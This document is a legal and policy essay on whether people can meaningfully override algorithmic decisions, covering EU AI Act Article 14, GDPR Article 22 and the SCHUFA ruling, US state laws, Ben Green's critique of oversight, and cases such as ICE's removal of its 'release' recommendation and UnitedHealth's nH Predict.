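According to the European Commission's *Article 14* page, the supplier of a high-risk system must enable the people who oversee it to do five things, "as appropriate and proportionate". They must be able to understand the system's limits, the meaning of its output, and people's tendency to rely on it too much. Under point (d), they must also be able to decide, "in any particular situation", not to use the system, or to disregard, override or reverse its output. Under point (e), they must be able to interrupt it with a stop button or something similar.

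Advice with free override meets point (d) of Article 14. So does a lenient shortlist, because a clinician can disregard the list by pressing "Other". The article does not explicitly limit how much effort an override may take, so a hospital could probably ask for a written reason. A three-hour wait for a supervisor's signature would be harder to defend, because the article also requires that people can oversee the system "effectively".

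A strict shortlist seems to fail these requirements, because the list is the system's output and a clinician who can enter only malaria, dengue or typhoid cannot disregard it. Adding an off-switch for outbreaks and database failures would satisfy point (e) but not point (d), because on an ordinary day Ana's clinician still couldn't act on what she knows about the floodwater. A switch that clinicians could use for a single patient would comply, but it would turn the strict list into a lenient one.

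The supplier could reply that the overseer doesn't have to be the clinician. Article 26, as it appears in *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), the law firm Osborne Clarke's marked-up copy of the Act, lets organisations arrange oversight as they like, provided the overseers have the necessary competence, training, authority and support. A hospital could hold its clinicians to the list and let a senior doctor override it. That might well comply if the senior doctor answers the phone while Ana is still in the building, but a committee that reviews a sample of cases every Friday couldn't reverse a decision in time.

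A bolder defence rests on the words "as appropriate and proportionate". Article 14 describes the aim of oversight as preventing or minimising risks to health, safety and fundamental rights. If a trial showed that clinicians made more mistakes with an "Other" button than without one, the supplier could argue that the button defeats that aim and so is not appropriate. But the words more naturally mean that the form of the override should suit the system, not that a supplier may leave it out. No court can settle the question until the duty applies.

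The same wording could also affect rules that allow overrides in only one direction. Spanish police officers may raise a woman's risk rating in VioGén but not lower it. The AI Act's high-risk list includes tools that police use to assess someone's risk of becoming a victim of crime. If VioGén counts as an AI system under the Act, which is debatable, then on a plain reading officers would need some way to reverse a rating that is too high. Spain could argue that the limit is proportionate because a rating that is too low is much more dangerous than one that is too high.

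The Act makes it harder to follow the model when a system identifies people by their faces or other physical features. Nobody may act on a match until two competent people have each confirmed it, although governments can waive this for policing, migration, border control and asylum. This is the reverse of most partial restrictions that firms use, which require a second signature when someone disagrees with the software.

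### When the duty begins

Most of the high-risk rules were due to apply from 2 August 2026. The Commission proposed a delay in November 2025, and the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) enacted it in July 2026, mainly because the technical standards were late. Article 14 will now apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses the Act lists individually, such as recruitment, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products that already have their own EU safety rules, such as medical devices.

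Systems already on the market or in use by then are exempt unless their design changes significantly. A private employer could therefore install a strict filter in November 2027 and keep it for years. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design doesn't change.

### When a score is already a decision

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" that has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The right does not apply to decisions that a contract requires, a law authorises or the person has explicitly agreed to.

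The Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) held in *SCHUFA Holding (Scoring)* (2023) that a decision can fall under Article 22 even if a human is involved. A lender had refused a woman a loan after receiving negative information about her from SCHUFA, a German credit agency. She asked SCHUFA for the data it held on her. It told her her score and roughly how it calculated scores, but withheld the factors and their weights as a trade secret. It added that its customers, not SCHUFA, made the loan decisions.

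The court held that SCHUFA's calculation was itself an automated decision if the score played "a determining role" in whether a bank gave credit. The German court that referred the case had found that a low score led banks to refuse in almost all cases. It had also pointed out that if only the bank made a decision, SCHUFA would owe the woman no explanation, and the bank couldn't give her one because it didn't know how SCHUFA had reached the score. Law360's *Major EU AI Banking Ruling Will Reverberate Across Sectors* quotes the CJEU's warning that treating the score as a mere "preparatory act" would let firms get round Article 22. Boardman's *CJEU confirms preparatory acts can be automated individual decisions* explains that the duty to comply therefore falls on the credit agency as well as the lender.

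The CJEU looked at what lenders did in practice, whereas Article 14 of the AI Act is about what overseers are able to do. A bank whose staff may override every score, but almost never do, could satisfy Article 14 and still fall under Article 22. High agreement doesn't prove that staff depend on the score, though. A loan officer who reads each file might reach the same answer as the score 95 times in 100, and the bank's records might not distinguish that officer from one who copies the score just as often.

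The recruiter's filter is an easy case because software alone discards 380 of the 400 applicants, and the GDPR's examples of automated decisions include online recruiting without human intervention. The recruiter's free choice among the remaining 20 does not change the outcome for the 380.

It is harder to say whether Article 22 covers the clinician's shortlist, because the shortlist excludes diagnoses rather than people. Ana's lawyer could argue that software alone ruled out a diagnosis of leptospirosis, and that this was more decisive than SCHUFA's score, which a bank could ignore. The hospital's lawyer would answer that the decision about Ana was the diagnosis of malaria, which a clinician chose. The SCHUFA ruling gives Ana's side some support, but it concerned a score that settled the whole outcome. If Article 22 did apply, the stricter rule for health data would require the hospital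 to have Ana's explicit consent or rely on a law serving a substantial public interest, along with safeguards for her rights.

The Commission's proposed amendments would move Article 22 away from a prohibition with limited exceptions, according to EDRi (2026), a network of digital-rights groups. EDRi's *Assessment of the first draft* (2026) reports that an early compromise text among EU governments appeared to drop that change. The governments agreed their negotiating position in October 2026, but talks can't start until the European Parliament has its own, according to White's *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus*. Parliament is expected to adopt its position in February 2027, according to KIberblick's *Daten-Omnibus* (2026).

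### American laws that reserve a decision for a professional

The United States has no general rule like Article 14, but some states reserve particular decisions for people. California's Physicians Make Decisions Act of 2024, in force since January 2025, covers health insurers that use software to judge whether treatment is medically necessary. The software may not deny, delay or change care based on medical necessity. A licensed physician or another qualified health professional must make that decision, after considering the treating provider's recommendation and the patient's history and circumstances.

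Other states have followed. A 2025 Texas law bars insurers' reviewers from using an automated system to make any part of an adverse decision. Since July 2026, Arizona has required a medical director to personally review each denial on grounds of medical necessity and use independent medical judgement. A 2025 Virginia law for the criminal courts allows software to make recommendations on matters such as bail and sentencing but requires the responsible official to decide.

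These laws specify who must decide more clearly than which options that person must have. A physician who signs every denial the software proposes has made each decision, but only formally. California's requirement to consider the individual patient makes that practice harder to defend, but an inspector would need to know how the physician reached the decision, which a signature doesn't show.

California's privacy regulations on automated decisions, which businesses must follow from January 2027, come closer to addressing the problem. They count a person as involved in a decision only if that person knows how to interpret the output, reviews it along with other relevant information, and has the authority to change the decision. A recruiter who is never told about the 380 discarded applicants does not meet these conditions for any of them.

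### Green's objection

In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Ben Green, an American scholar of government technology, examined 41 policies that call for human oversight. Some prohibit fully automated decisions, some stress the official's discretion, and some require human input to be "meaningful". All of them, he argues, assume that people can spot and correct an algorithm's errors, but the evidence suggests that people often can't. He adds that such rules can make things worse, because a government can justify adopting a flawed algorithm by pointing to the person who is supposed to catch its mistakes, and can blame that person afterwards.

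Doctors' oversight of claims at the American health insurer Cigna may have existed mainly on paper. ProPublica reported in 2023 that the company's doctors had rejected more than 300,000 payment requests over two months, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. Cigna disputed the account. If the report is right, these rejections would have satisfied a law requiring a doctor's decision in form only.

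Green proposes instead that, before adopting an algorithm, an agency should have to justify using one for that decision at all and produce evidence that the proposed oversight works. The public would then review the justification, and the agency could go ahead only with democratic approval. If nobody can oversee an algorithm properly, Green's remedy may be not to use it. He doesn't propose letting it decide without an official.

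Green's test and Article 14 could conflict on shortlists. If a hospital proved that its own clinicians diagnosed more patients correctly with a strict list than with a lenient one or none, the strict list might pass the test but still break the AI Act. A free override that nobody had tested would fail the test, even though it would comply with point (d).

One could reply to Green that the evidence is more mixed than his conclusion suggests. Professionals' overrides are often wrong, but call screeners in Allegheny County followed the faulty scores less often than the correct ones. Green could accept this and say that other agencies should have to show the same before relying on their staff.

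Another reply is that people in the loop do more than correct errors. In *Humans in the Loop* (2023), Rebecca Crootof, Margot Kaminski and Nicholson Price write that a person may also keep the service running when the software fails, give reasons for a decision, treat the person affected with respect, or slow the process down. A clinician who is no better than the model at diagnosis might still be worth having for some of these roles. But most override laws don't specify which role the person is meant to fill, so an agency can defend keeping someone who is no good at correcting errors by saying she has a different role. Liu and Xu, for instance, would let AI alone decide routine matters such as data entry and reserve the final decision for humans in high-risk work, but we can't tell from the level of risk whether the human's decision will be any good.

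The practical objection to Green's proposal is that a small town can't afford to run a trial on its caseworkers every time a supplier updates a model, and last year's trial may no longer apply. This is a good reason to let agencies share evidence and to check results after adoption as well as before. It is a weaker reason to skip the evidence, because the town would still be relying on untested oversight. The law could also combine the two approaches by requiring a right to override as a minimum and proof that it works as a further condition.

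### Who removes the options

Rules about overriding protect the last step of a decision, but whoever chose the options may have already settled the matter. The political scientists Peter Bachrach and Morton Baratz argued in 1962 that power includes keeping a question from coming up. *The Illusion of Opting in AI-Mediated Consequential Decisions* (Ji, 2026) makes a related argument about AI. The essay is mainly about life choices such as careers, but it also discusses institutions that measure need by predicted cost or merit by a score. It argues that these measures determine which possibilities look realistic before anyone chooses. Ji adds that debates about oversight focus on the professional using the system and neglect the person whose future it affects.

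Whoever removes an option from a list rejects it in every later case, but the record of each case names only the person who chose from the remaining options. In 2017, the US immigration agency, ICE, removed an option from the Risk Classification Assessment, a program that helped its officers decide whether to detain people facing deportation. The program scored each person's risk of absconding and danger to the public, and could recommend detention, recommend release, or leave the decision to a supervisor. Reuters reported in 2018 that ICE had removed "release" from the possible recommendations.

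Officers could still release people, so their options were never strictly limited, but releases became rare in New York. According to figures in a lawsuit that the New York Civil Liberties Union helped to bring in 2020, ICE's office there released about 47 per cent of people rated low-risk between 2013 and June 2017, and about 3 per cent over the next two years or so. The government also adopted a much harsher detention policy in 2017, so the missing recommendation can't explain the whole fall and may explain little of it. In March 2020 a federal judge ordered the office to stop refusing release across the board and to consider people individually.

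The change also affected which detentions counted as overrides. Before it, an officer who detained someone the program would have released had to override its recommendation, and an auditor could count such cases. Afterwards, the same detention either agreed with the program or followed a referral to a supervisor. The number of overrides could therefore fall even if no officer's judgement had improved.

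UnitedHealth, the largest American health insurer, reportedly restricted its staff with a performance target. Its subsidiary NaviHealth used a model called nH Predict to forecast how long older patients would need to stay in a rehabilitation facility. The health news outlet STAT reported in November 2023 that managers had told staff to keep stays within 1 per cent of the forecast. UnitedHealth has said the model is only a guide and doesn't decide coverage.

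If the one per cent margin applied to each patient, an employee could change a forecast of 20 days by less than five hours. If it applied to the average of an employee's cases, it would work more like the floor that Frankel recommends for hiring managers. For fifty patients with forecasts of 20 days each, or 1,000 days in all, the employee could add ten days in total. One patient with an infected wound could use all ten, and the employee could then lengthen another patient's forecast only by shortening someone else's. A margin this narrow makes sense only if staff have almost no information that isn't already in the model.

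Patients' families sued in federal court in Minnesota in November 2023. In February 2025 the judge dismissed most of the claims because federal Medicare law overrides them, but let the claims for breach of contract and of the duty of good faith continue. The plan documents had told members that clinical staff and physicians would make the decisions, and the families argue that the model made them instead. The judge didn't decide whether that is true. Under a separate federal rule for these plans, the government told insurers in 2024 that they may use an algorithm to predict the length of a stay, but may not end a patient's care on that prediction alone.

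### Safeguards on making the list

If removing an option is a decision, the organisation should have to explain it. It could publish the rule behind the list: the target coverage, the options the model can never offer, who chose them, and when they last changed. ICE's change would then have been public immediately instead of a year later. A hospital can disclose that its lists have a coverage target of 93 per cent and never include 40 named diseases without revealing how the model works. Suppliers may still object that this exposes trade secrets, as SCHUFA did about its weights. The CJEU went some way towards requiring such explanations in a later case, in 2025. It held that people can demand an explanation of how an automated decision about them was reached, and that a regulator or court should weigh any claim of secrecy.

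Publication helps only in general, so the organisation should also record, for each case, the options shown, the options removed, the model's probabilities and, where the expert disagreed, the answer she would have given. The AI Act requires organisations to keep a high-risk system's automatic logs for at least six months, according to Osborne Clarke's text, but the Act does not explicitly require them to log which options a list left out. Six months may also be too short if a patient's real illness emerges a year later, unless other laws on medical records require longer retention.

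Appeals can correct individual mistakes if the reviewer may choose from the full set of options, but few people appeal. The families suing UnitedHealth allege that about 0.2 per cent of members appeal a denied claim, and that more than 90 per cent of those appeals succeed. On those figures, appeals would reverse about 18 denials in every 10,000. People with strong cases are more likely to appeal, so the success rate doesn't show that 90 per cent of all denials were wrong. But some of the 9,980 denials that nobody appealed were probably wrong too.

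People also can't appeal against a list they don't know exists. The AI Act will require organisations to tell people when certain high-risk systems are used to make or assist decisions about them. That duty covers the uses the Act lists individually, such as recruitment, so it would reach the 380 applicants but not usually a patient whose clinician uses a diagnostic device. The Act's impact assessments, in which an organisation describes the likely harms, its oversight and its arrangements for complaints, have the same gap. Public bodies, private firms that provide public services, and some lenders and insurers must complete one. Most private employers don't have to, and Osborne Clarke's text requires those who do to send the results to a regulator but doesn't require them to publish the results.

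An outside auditor can find mistakes that nobody appeals. The auditor would draw patients at random, have doctors diagnose them without the list, and check how often the list contained the right answer. A sample of 200 would measure coverage to within about four percentage points, enough to tell the 93 per cent in the earlier example from the 84 per cent at which the list stops helping. But it would include only about ten patients from a group that makes up 5 per cent of the total, too few to estimate coverage well for that group, so the auditor should deliberately include more. Using the hospital's own confirmed diagnoses would be cheaper but could miss the worst failures, because a clinician who can't enter leptospirosis has less reason to order the test for it.

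When an audit finds that a list wrongly omitted an option, Ji's principle of "counterfactual reparation" would require the organisation to acknowledge the lost alternative and repair what it can. An employer could invite the applicants its filter wrongly discarded to apply for the next vacancy, and a hospital could recall patients for testing. Both would need the record of what was removed, which is a practical reason to keep it for longer than six months.
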